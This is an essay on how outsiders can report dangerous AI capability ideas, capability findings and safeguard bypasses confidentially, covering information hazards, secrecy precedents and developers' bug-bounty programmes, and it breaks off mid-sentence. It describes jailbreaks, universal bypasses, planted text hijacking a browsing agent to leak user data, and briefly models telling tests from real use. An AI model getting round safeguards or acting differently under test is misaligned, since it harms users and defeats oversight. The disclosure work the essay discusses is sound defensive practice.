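# Confidential channels for outsiders to report dangerous AI capability ideas and findings

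## What outsiders might report, and what a channel has to do

People outside AI companies sometimes learn things about AI that could do harm if widely known. They may think of a training method that would make AI systems much more capable, or notice that a commercially available model can do something dangerous. A confidential channel lets them tell someone who can assess the information and act on it, without making it public. Software companies have long taken reports of security flaws this way, but their methods suit only some of what an outsider might find out about AI.

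One user of LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write, described having an idea for getting existing AI systems to deal with the world in a more humanlike way, with no new architecture, and not posting it because it might advance AI capabilities. The user also doubted that it would, since amateurs who think they have made a breakthrough are mostly wrong, and the most likely reply from anyone in the field was that somebody had already tried it and nothing interesting had happened. The options the user listed included posting the idea anyway, telling a friend closer to AI research, emailing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI), asking the chatbot Claude and doing what it said, spending a week or more on tests, and forgetting the whole thing. The user told a friend and then let it drop. That was a reasonable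 choice but a weak way to find out whether the idea mattered, because no single friend knows the whole field and a half-formed idea is hard to explain to someone who does not share the background.

An earlier forum post by porby, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), imagined a case with far higher stakes. An independent researcher studying how models behave on inputs unlike their training data stumbles on a trick that makes models learn far faster. With it, a model small enough to train on the researcher's own workstation predicts text better than text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The trick also seems to make models more helpful and honest, so it would be useful to safety researchers. But telling the wrong person could "shorten timelines by approximately 100%", meaning that very powerful AI would arrive more or less immediately, and the researcher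 has no trusted contacts in the field. Porby admitted that the premise was exaggerated and expected similar real cases to be much less extreme.

Porby proposed a private hub. Anyone could easily submit a question, paper or piece of code, but reading submissions would require explicit approval, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive ones. Some of the approved readers would have to monitor submissions and guide people without access. Porby described the plan to about a dozen people, who thought it might be useful if it took off, but none of them was keen to do the reading. A dozen replies from 2022 are thin evidence, and they came from people considering unpaid work on top of their own research. Still, they suggest that the main difficulty is finding readers, since software for a private inbox is cheap and the people qualified to read the submissions already have other work.

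### Three things an outsider may hold

The forum user and porby's researcher both had a *capability idea*, meaning an idea, such as a training method, that would make AI systems markedly more capable or more dangerous if used. A mundane example would be a new order for a model's training texts that halves the computing needed to train it. Nobody, including the person who had the idea, knows whether it works until someone runs the experiment.

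A *capability finding* is evidence that an existing AI system can do something dangerous. Suppose a hobbyist asks a general-purpose chatbot to tidy the code of an old home router, and the chatbot points out a security hole unknown to the manufacturer. The discovery may do some good, but it also shows that the model can find unknown flaws, and a criminal could ask it the same question. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system for reports of this sort, drawing on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It lists likely finders, from the developers' own staff to unaffiliated researchers who test a model after its release.

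*Jailbreak* usually means a *safeguard bypass*, a way to make a model give help that its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a pupil might find a wording that makes an AI homework tutor give the full answer when its developer set it up to give only hints.

These categories overlap. A bypass is about as serious as the ability it uncovers, and people often discover dangerous abilities through a bypass. An outsider who builds a tool around an existing model, enabling it to do work it could not do alone, has both an idea and a finding. The distinction still matters because it determines who can act on the report.

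A bypass has an owner. The developer of the homework tutor can retrain it or add a filter, then ask the pupil to try again. The developer wants the hole closed, and so does anyone who reports it in good faith. (A model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download is the awkward exception, since the developer cannot call the copies back.)

A capability finding usually has an owner too, but much of the remedy may depend on other people. The developer can restrict access to the model or withdraw it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists steps that only others can take: governments can press DNA synthesis companies to screen orders better, cloud computing companies can refuse to host a model, and security companies can use a model's hacking skill to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. These steps take time. According to the proposal,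 there will be enough time only if hostile people either do not yet know that the capability exists or cannot get access to a system that has it. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, the dangerous improvement is to an open-source biological design tool. Access is then hard to limit, so governments can only track progress and slowly build up countermeasures.

A capability idea may have no owner and no fix. If one order of training texts works better than another, nobody can patch that, and anyone who hears of it and has the computing power can use it. A recipient who wants to help can do little except keep quiet, put the idea to some protective use, or warn the few people who plan for faster progress. Reporting a training idea also creates a conflict of interest that hardly arises with a bypass, which a developer will want to close. AI developers are the best equipped to tell whether a training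 idea works, but they also have the most to gain from using it.

### Information that does harm by being true

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) named what worries these people. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, a training method that does not work is not an information hazard, however much it frightens its inventor. But neither the inventor nor the recipient can know at the start whether the method works, so for a while both have to treat one that probably doesn't as if it were dangerous.

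A report can be dangerous even without the details. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is harmful without any specification. A physicist with the right training needed little guidance beyond the idea of making a bomb by nuclear fission, and even the news that somebody has succeeded can set others to work. Capability ideas tend to be idea hazards. A competent team would need little more than the summary "Change the order of the texts and you halve the cost." A capability finding can be even more dangerous in summary, because if the model is on public sale, a would-be attacker can learn which product to buy from one sentence on what it can do.

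Even published facts can carry what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do damage has many possible methods to consider, and talking about one of them shortens the search. Porby gives a mild example. A researcher wants to base safety work on results from an obscure subfield, but suspects that people building more capable AI have overlooked those results. The researcher cannot ask in public whether anyone has already done the work without drawing attention to the results.

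Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort infers that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a recipient who answers a stranger's odd email with visible alarm reveals that the idea may be important, and the stranger may tell others.

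An idea that counts as an information hazard may still be worth sharing, because its harms have to be weighed against the benefits of openness. Bostrom catalogued ways that knowledge can cause harm, but he expressly declined to do this weighing or to estimate how common or serious the harms are.

### Outsiders and employees

Most public debate about reporting AI dangers has concerned employees who report their employer, and their position differs from an outsider's. An employee can usually supply documents, knows who made which decision, and complains about conduct, such as a skipped test or a hidden result. The employer can also retaliate. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* noted that in 2024 American AI companies' employees and contracted testers had no whistleblower protection, and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

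An outsider here is someone who has no job or contract with the organisation that could act on the report. Outsiders are freer to speak than insiders but much easier to ignore, because they may have no wrongdoing to allege, no document to show and no way to assure the recipient that they are competent. An engineer at one AI company who finds a flaw in a rival's model is an outsider to the rival, but a freelance tester under contract to the rival is not. A law that protects employees from dismissal does not help a forum user with an untested idea, who cannot lose a job over it and needs a qualified reader.

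### Five jobs

Software security offers the most developed account of what such a reader has to do. Its standard practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed time. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers deal with each other. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. When this process is adapted to cover ideas as well as flaws, the recipient has five jobs: to receive a report, sort it, assess it, act on it and answer the person who sent it.

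Whoever runs a channel has to tell senders what to include in a report, how to send it safely and who will read it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises software makers on this in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guidance recommends that companies state the minimum a report must contain and consider accepting anonymous reports. Such a minimum is an obstacle for someone reporting a capability idea, because a summary detailed enough to show that the idea is worth reading may already reveal it.

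Sorting, or triage, means quickly judging which reports look credible and urgent enough for assessment, which is a closer examination. Assessing a bypass or a finding can be as simple as giving the same model the same request. Assessing an idea may require a training run, which costs money and leaves the assessor with a model that has the dangerous capability. Assessment can also carry legal risks. If a model works out something that the United States treats as a nuclear secret, the person who prompted it may face criminal penalties. Proving that a model can design an illegal drug is a crime if the only way to prove it is to make the drug.

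In CERT/CC's scheme, both the software maker and an outside coordinator receive, check and rank reports, but only the maker prepares the patch. A recipient who cannot fix the problem must therefore know who can, and have some standing with them. The scheme is also designed for cases where there will be a remedy and the public will be told about it. A capability idea may have no remedy to announce, and so no natural date for ending the secrecy.

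The last job, answering the reporter, is easy to neglect. CISA suggests that companies contact the reporter within two or three business days, send regular updates and let the reporter check the fix. This is partly a matter of courtesy, but people who see no trustworthy route, or who hear nothing back, may also decide to publish, which would alert the people they were worried about. Replies about capability ideas also need care, because confirming that an idea works would reveal the most valuable fact in the file, which the sender may not have known.

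A channel can fail by leaking a report to people who would misuse it, or by missing a true warning among the false ones, which will probably be the great majority. According to CISA, the common shortcut of sending security reports to the ordinary customer-support desk carries both risks, because staff there may overlook a report or accidentally disclose it.

Precautions against leaks tend to make a channel more likely to miss important reports, and vice versa. More readers, with a wider range of expertise, would miss less, but any of them could disclose what they read. CISA likewise warns that embargoes, the agreed periods of silence before a flaw becomes public, are more likely to leak when more people take part. Cranks add to the risk of missing something important. An inbox that invites strangers to send in dangerous AI breakthroughs will attract many of them, and Bostrom observes that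 serious academics avoid subjects that attract crackpots, for fear of looking flaky themselves.

### Whom to tell

An outsider with a dangerous idea or finding has five main options, and there is a good argument for each. They can tell no one, since an idea they never share cannot leak and does no harm if it was wrong. They can publish, which informs everyone who might build a defence and stops any gatekeeper from burying the facts. They can tell the model's developer, who knows the model best and can change or withdraw it, often within days. They can tell an independent coordinator, who can warn several developers at once and has no product of its own to protect. Or they can tell a government, which can compel companies to act, handle secrets under law and reach the hospitals, power grids and laboratories that would have to defend themselves.

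## Doing without a channel: silence and open publication

An outsider who either tells no one or publishes openly does not need a confidential channel. Both choices have serious defenders, and much of their disagreement is about who would make better use of the information.

### The case for silence

Publication cannot be undone, but someone who keeps an idea secret can still disclose it later. This difference matters most when people cannot tell whether their idea is important. If it is worthless, they lose almost nothing by keeping quiet, and if it works, waiting keeps their other options open.

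Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, took this argument close to its limit. Leake was writing for people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims they ought to have. Far more people and money go into making AI more capable than into aligning it, so an idea that is useful for both will mostly speed up capabilities. Leake therefore wanted authors to ask whether a post would help alignment more than it helped capabilities, and thought that almost nothing passed this test. Leake didn't accept the excuse that an idea was already public, since few people make full use of what is public and a reminder spreads it further. Leake told readers who wondered where they could share such work privately that there was no infrastructure for it, so they should keep their ideas to themselves and, if they found that hard, think about something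 other than AI.

This was a personal appeal and bound nobody. In the discussion that followed, Leake said the aim was to make people weigh the decision, and that some theoretical work on what goals to give an AI was fine to publish.

One reply answered Leake with arithmetic. Suppose that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, that work would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing and this halved their pace, safety research would slow by 50%. On these numbers silence looks like a terrible bargain. But the sum treats all research as average, and the ideas that worry Leake are the exceptions. Another participant pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that alignment researchers helped to develop and that OpenAI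 used to turn an odd text predictor into a popular product. (The author of the arithmetic doubted that the method had made so much difference.)

Vanessa Kosoy's *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (2020) had proposed something less drastic, a public debate leading to shared, voluntary guidelines covering where to get advice and what precautions to take when testing a new algorithm. Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Kosoy accepted that some results would be worth publishing even though they would bring powerful AI closer, because they made a good outcome more likely.

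Choosing the criteria was the hard part. Kosoy suggested rating a result by how much it contributed to the missing ingredients of very powerful AI, how practical it was and how surprising it was. This requires a list of the missing ingredients, which might itself be dangerous to publish, but if the guidelines were kept secret, people could not debate them. Another participant proposed starting more simply, with a list of trusted people willing to give feedback in confidence.

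The field never adopted a common policy, though at least one company wrote its own. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI company, divides projects into secret ones, which staff may discuss only with selected individuals, private ones, which they may discuss only with selected groups, and public ones. The default is "need to know", and ideally staff should not know how many secret projects exist. If someone asks directly, though, they should admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why. An outsider who confides in a friend cannot enforce secrecy the way a company can, by choosing its staff and dismissing anyone who talks.

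### What happened to MIRI's policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried secrecy on a larger scale. In its *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts for understanding AI, and Soares argued that nobody could predict what such concepts would lead to. He contrasted two examples, interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation and does nothing to make computers faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory, however, was central to inventing the methods used in programs that recognise cats, even though an engineer can build such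 a program without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's work turned out to be more like probability theory, its dangers might take five or ten years to appear.

Soares also gave a psychological reason for the policy. MIRI's researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and that they thought more freely on closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. He conceded that making it harder to work with like-minded people elsewhere was a real drawback of the policy.

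Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), if only because it would show others where such a step led. The result is hard to interpret. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders could not help him decide because they had not seen the work. That is a serious drawback of secrecy, even if secrecy did not cause the failure.

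Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default at the end of 2020. The institute then began to scale back its alignment research and, in 2023, turned to communications and governance (MIRI, 2024). By the end of 2025, it supported only "a small amount" of alignment research in-house (MIRI, 2025). It seems never to have formally withdrawn the 2018 policy, though there is now little research for the policy to cover.

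MIRI has since proposed that governments impose a version of the same restraint on everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that the United States and China would sign first, though no government has adopted it. Article VIII would restrict research on several subjects, including training methods that dramatically reduce the computing needed for systems approaching superintelligence (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). An international body would monitor some of this research, and signatories could not conduct or share the rest, or allow anyone in their territory to do so. The law would then govern whether an outsider in those countries could share such findings.

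### Telling a trusted few

Staying silent also rules out any defence, so many people prefer to tell someone they trust. In *How to disclose a new x-risk?*, harsimony (2022) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how to report a newly discovered threat to humanity's survival without advertising it. Commenters suggested writing to Nick Bostrom, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, or someone senior at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. harsimony doubted somebody like Esvelt would answer a stranger. Others thought he would, or would at least know which junior colleague to pass the message to.

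The most useful advice came from two people who worked on biological risks and offered to take such messages themselves. Gregory Lewis would much rather have people bother him with a mistaken worry than see a real danger spread because somebody was too nervous to write. He asked them to leave out the details at first. A member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team made the same request, linked to a short contact form that allowed anonymous messages, and offered to arrange a more secure conversation if needed. Leaving out details at first avoids some of the difficulty of describing a dangerous idea to a stranger, since the first message only has to establish that a conversation is worth having. Biosecurity researchers have also proposed a formal hotline.

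One participant defended silence even here, arguing that drawing attention to a man-made threat can easily increase the danger, while reducing it can be very hard. Even if the trusted experts do excellent work, companies in a race may ignore it. This objection is good when the experts can't act on what they learn, as is often the case with a training idea, but much weaker when they can warn a hospital or get a developer to restrict a model.

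### The unilateralist's curse

Silence also requires everyone who has the idea to keep quiet, and these people may not know of one another. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Everyone in the group means well, but the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about publishing.

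Suppose that *n* people each hold an idea that would be better kept quiet, and that each, independently, has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that any one of them keeps quiet is 1 − *p*, so the chance that they all do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the idea gets out is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 65%. With fifty people, it is over 99%. To lower the risk for a group of ten to 10%, each member would have to reduce their chance of error to about 1%.

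Judgements are rarely independent in practice. If all ten people have read the same essays and would make the same mistakes, the risk is closer to that of a single person. The formula also covers only the case where release is wrong. When release is right and any one person can block it, the same arithmetic gives the chance of wrongful suppression, so a channel that needs every reviewer's consent before it warns anybody has the curse in reverse.

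Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to one another, or defer to what the group would decide, and become more reluctant to act alone. If the ten people vote and release requires at least six votes, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 65% to about one in 7,000, provided that everyone respects the vote. A participant in the debate that Kosoy started similarly argued that if researchers consult senior colleagues first, the least careful person no longer makes the decision, though the least careful organisation still may.

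A lone outsider cannot hold a vote, because they don't know who the other nine are or whether they exist. To find them, the outsider would have to describe the idea to people who may not have had it, and each of those people could then release it.

### How physicists kept fission quiet

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, saw that if a splitting uranium nucleus gave off neutrons, these might split further nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in the United States and France to hold back their measurements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined, and in April it published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. That one refusal was enough to end the silence, and the American groups published too. Within days of the Paris paper, two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth,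 wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

A second attempt, in 1940, went better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that the US National Research Council control what journals printed about fission. The council set up a Reference Committee under Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, and Breit ran its uranium subcommittee. Henry Smyth described the procedure, which was entirely voluntary, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project. When editors doubted whether a paper should appear, they sent it to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it to the other five members of the subcommittee and then told the editor what they had decided.

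Authors who delayed publication could still get credit later. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that common uranium might be converted into a new element that would also fission. He agreed to wait, and the *Physical Review* printed his paper in 1946 with its original date of receipt. Some sensitive findings were still published. In June 1940 the same journal published the discovery of element 93, the step before plutonium, and British physicists protested.

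The secrecy may have made a difference. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that pure graphite would work in a reactor and kept the measurement secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. If Fermi's group had published its measurement, someone might have caught Bothe's error, though historians disagree about how much his result influenced the choice of heavy water.

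But the silence was itself informative. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched a library for foreign scientists' responses to a discovery he had made about fission. He found none, but noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on British work, so his letter was only one of several prompts.

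Flyorov could notice the gap because a whole field had stopped publishing. Nobody will notice that an unknown person didn't post on a forum, so an outsider's silence gives away much less. The committee's success is also hard to repeat, because fission was a small field that published in a few journals, whose editors could stop a paper. Someone with an idea about AI can put it online in an afternoon without asking anyone.

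### The case for publication

Software security has a strong tradition of publishing flaws. In the early 1990s, people who reported a flaw privately often waited months or years while the software's maker did nothing. From 1993 they could post the details on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that criminals might already know about the flaw, that customers could not protect themselves from flaws they didn't know about, and that companies had little reason to pay for a fix if they faced no public embarrassment. Good evidence supports the last claim. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a software maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The coordinated disclosure that most companies now ask for relies on the same pressure, because the finder will eventually publish.

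Paul Christiano made a different argument for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests whether AI models can do dangerous things. The group was deciding how much to share about agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Christiano wanted it to share test tasks, results, accounts of what agents did well and badly, and even small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results.

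Christiano thought the greatest danger over the next few years was surprise. Developers who underestimate their own system will guard it badly, and even careful ones may wrongly assume that it cannot tell a test from real use. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities, but the people racing to build AI would learn little from published evaluations, because they work with the models every day and are already pushing about as hard as they can. He guessed that wider understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from faster progress. He called the second figure a wild guess and said that the post was not a complete or convincing argument.

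Part of Christiano's case was that progress made now uses up easy gains that somebody would otherwise make later. He estimated that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would delay later progress by about half a day, once investment had caught up. Time at that later stage might be worth twice as much for safety research, because there would be more powerful systems to study, so the half day gained would make up for the day lost. But he acknowledged that the later delay could be anywhere from zero to 0.9 of a day, and at zero the whole day is lost. He was also writing when companies spent billions on larger models and comparatively little on agents. They now invest heavily in agents, so fewer easy gains remain and the argument is weaker.

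Christiano also had an answer to the unilateralist's curse. He agreed that small groups should not take risks that most informed people oppose, but he believed that most researchers who think about AI safety favoured sharing this sort of information. He said he would become more doubtful if he were wrong about that. An outsider with an unusual training idea cannot make the same defence, because nobody else has had a chance to form an opinion about the idea.

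Christiano's argument is about capability findings, and I would not extend it to ideas. Governments can learn what a model can do from a published test result. If someone publishes a method for training the same model at half the cost, governments learn very little they can use, and everyone else gets the method. Christiano thought that recent progress had come mainly from scale and general efficiency gains, and such a method would add to those gains.

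### When defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine why publication helps defenders in some fields and attackers in others. The factors they consider include whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the information independently. They warned that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from the debate about software flaws. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, but that doesn't mean publishing AI research will.

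Software is an especially favourable case for open publication. The maker of a web browser can write one patch for a security flaw and send it to millions of computers, after which the published details are nearly useless to an attacker. A safeguard bypass in a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers is fairly similar. If the developer has ignored private reports, publication may be the only way to get the bypass fixed.

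Now suppose that a commercially available model can help people forge convincing medical records. Hospitals could learn to check for forgeries, but each would have to change its own procedures, while a forger needs only an account with the developer. An early public announcement may still help hospitals if forgers are already using the model. If they are not, it gives forgers a head start. Publication may be right a few months later, once the hospitals have been warned.

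The case for open publication usually looks weaker for a capability idea, which may have no fix. Publishing a cheaper training method would help safety researchers, but no faster than it helped everyone else. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), thought that researchers should publish potentially harmful work alongside a discussion of technologies or policies that could limit the harm. This is sensible where such remedies exist, but a general training method may have none.

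The best argument for publication is that somebody else will find the idea anyway. If several laboratories are about to discover it, an outsider's silence only means that the public learns of it a little later. How often this happens is an empirical question, and a delay can be useful even when discovery is certain. Who finds out also matters, because a method known only to two large companies is less dangerous than one that anybody can apply to a freely downloadable model for a few thousand dollars.

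### Ideas that nobody may discuss

Another problem with secrecy is that nobody can refute a hidden idea. In one LessWrong discussion, a user who evaluated language models for a living claimed to know where to look for a breakthrough that might close half the remaining distance to human-level AI. The user would have been willing to spend $20,000 on computing to test the idea if that had seemed good for the world, but had decided to leave it alone and would not say what it was. Another participant objected, "If you explained the idea, we could shoot it down!" Without an explanation, readers could neither check the frightening claim nor stop worrying about it. The first user had at least written down and stored specific predictions, and the critic asked for a date by which their failure would count against the idea.

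Silence can also keep people from learning that an idea is weak. Several experienced researchers who replied to Leake said that newcomers tend to overestimate their ideas, and one warned that people too frightened to investigate an idea may keep overrating it. The researchers added that a broad idea is worth little without evidence that it works, since the laboratories have more ideas than they can test. On this view, a successful experiment deserves protection, but an untested idea is much safer to share than its inventor fears. That seems right for most ideas, though a few are so easy to test that anyone who hears them can get that evidence within a day.

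The same researchers worried that people who are afraid to say something dangerous become afraid to think about it. MIRI had observed this too, but concluded the opposite, that its staff would think better if they kept their work private. Both could be right, because a closed group keeps its members' ideas private and still gives them colleagues to argue with, whereas a person working alone in silence has nobody to point out mistakes.

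Some options also fall between silence and full publicity. In 2019, OpenAI released smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 first and the largest months later. Staged release suits a developer who controls the model, but an idea is harder to release in stages because the first stage may give away the rest. In the debate that Kosoy started, one participant suggested putting a mildly worrying result in an obscure paper under a pseudonym, where collaborators could find it among thousands of others. Another replied that software that compares writing styles might later unmask the author and draw attention to those papers.

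## Reporting to the AI developer

An outsider who finds a dangerous flaw in a commercial AI model should usually first tell the company that runs it. The company's staff can repeat the test on the same version of the model, check their records for other people trying the same thing, change the filters around the model and, if necessary, switch it off, all without making the flaw public. Any other recipient would probably have to contact the company anyway, which takes time and reveals the flaw to more people.

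Anthropic had to make such a repair in June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Only the developer could make that trade-off, because nobody else could retrain the classifier or see how many customers it would inconvenience.

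One report can also protect later models. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, its testers checked that bypasses from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

These are good reasons to tell the developer about a safeguard bypass in a model that runs only on its own servers. They are weaker reasons to report a capability finding, since other people may have to supply much of the remedy. With a capability idea, the developer's skill and computing power are part of the danger.

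### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI offers its largest rewards for ordinary software flaws. An exceptional critical flaw can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and bonuses that OpenAI announced in November 2026 can bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI's highest advertised reward for defeating a model's biological safeguards is $50,000.

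In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems specific to AI. The programme accepts reports, for example, that text planted by a stranger can take over OpenAI's browsing agent and make it leak the user's private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. SecurityWeek reported that the programme runs on Bugcrowd, a company that handles bounty reports for other organisations, and largely follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty.

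Jailbreaks are outside its scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a definite fix, but a capability idea will rarely have such a fix.

Anthropic also separates reports about software from reports about model behaviour. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), people who report a security flaw in its systems can expect an acknowledgement within three business days. The company promises to keep their names private and not to sue those who act in good faith. It asks people to send jailbreaks and other safety concerns to a separate email address, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The policy sets no deadline for answering these reports.

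Neither company seems to have a programme designed for capability findings that don't involve bypassing safeguards. The hobbyist whose chatbot found an unknown vulnerability in a router, for example, did not bypass any. At Anthropic, such a report would naturally go to the safety address. At OpenAI, the hobbyist would have to hope for an exception or use a general reporting form.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI flaw researchers they spoke to had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or could not tell which one applied to the flaw they had found. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, including Anthropic's security form but not the OpenAI and Google forms in the survey.

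The developers also complained about missing details in reports. To repair a model, they need to know its exact version and how the reporter accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the reporter to volunteer the rest. An outsider can avoid some delay by including these details even if the form doesn't require them.

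### Weapons bypasses and hacking bypasses

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for ways to bypass their models' safeguards that could help someone make a weapon. They are mainly interested in universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. When OpenAI opened a version of its biological programme in April 2026, entrants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five prohibited questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

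Anthropic's programme grew out of a bounty that it ran with HackerOne, another company that manages such schemes. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. The programme now covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it too requires an application and an NDA.

Anthropic treats hacking differently. When it restored access to Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme for reporting ways to bypass the model's cyber safeguards. The programme's terms are much looser, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper has found several universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

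| Programme | Who may report | Top reward | When the reporter may speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological bypasses | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | The NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic, weapons bypasses | Accepted applicants | $25,000 when announced in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Once the reporter and Anthropic have agreed on timing |

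Users of the cyber programme may also report the same bypass to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure led Anthropic to make this programme more open, since the risk from weapons is no less severe. They may be right, but there is also a practical reason to be stricter about weapons. A leaked answer about biology may stay dangerous for much longer than a bypass that helps someone find a hole in a web browser, because the browser's maker can patch the hole and there is no equivalent fix for human vulnerability to a new pathogen.

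This reason supports keeping the model's harmful answers secret, but it is a much weaker justification for permanently barring a researcher from disclosing that a bypass existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to close it.

Anthropic sets deadlines for disclosure when it reports flaws in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's usual window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A researcher who finds a weapons bypass through Anthropic's own bounty gets no such date. The cases differ because a patch can close a software hole completely, while a classifier may still miss variations on a bypass. However, a long embargo would deal with that problem better than a permanent one.

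### The cyber severity scale

Amazon's report led to government restrictions as well as a new classifier. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States. Because it couldn't reliably check nationality right away, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

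Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Its staff found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had just restricted, though Anthropic also said that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. Developers and officials had no common measure of a bypass's severity.

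With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic then began work on one. The draft that Anthropic published is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a bypass on four things:

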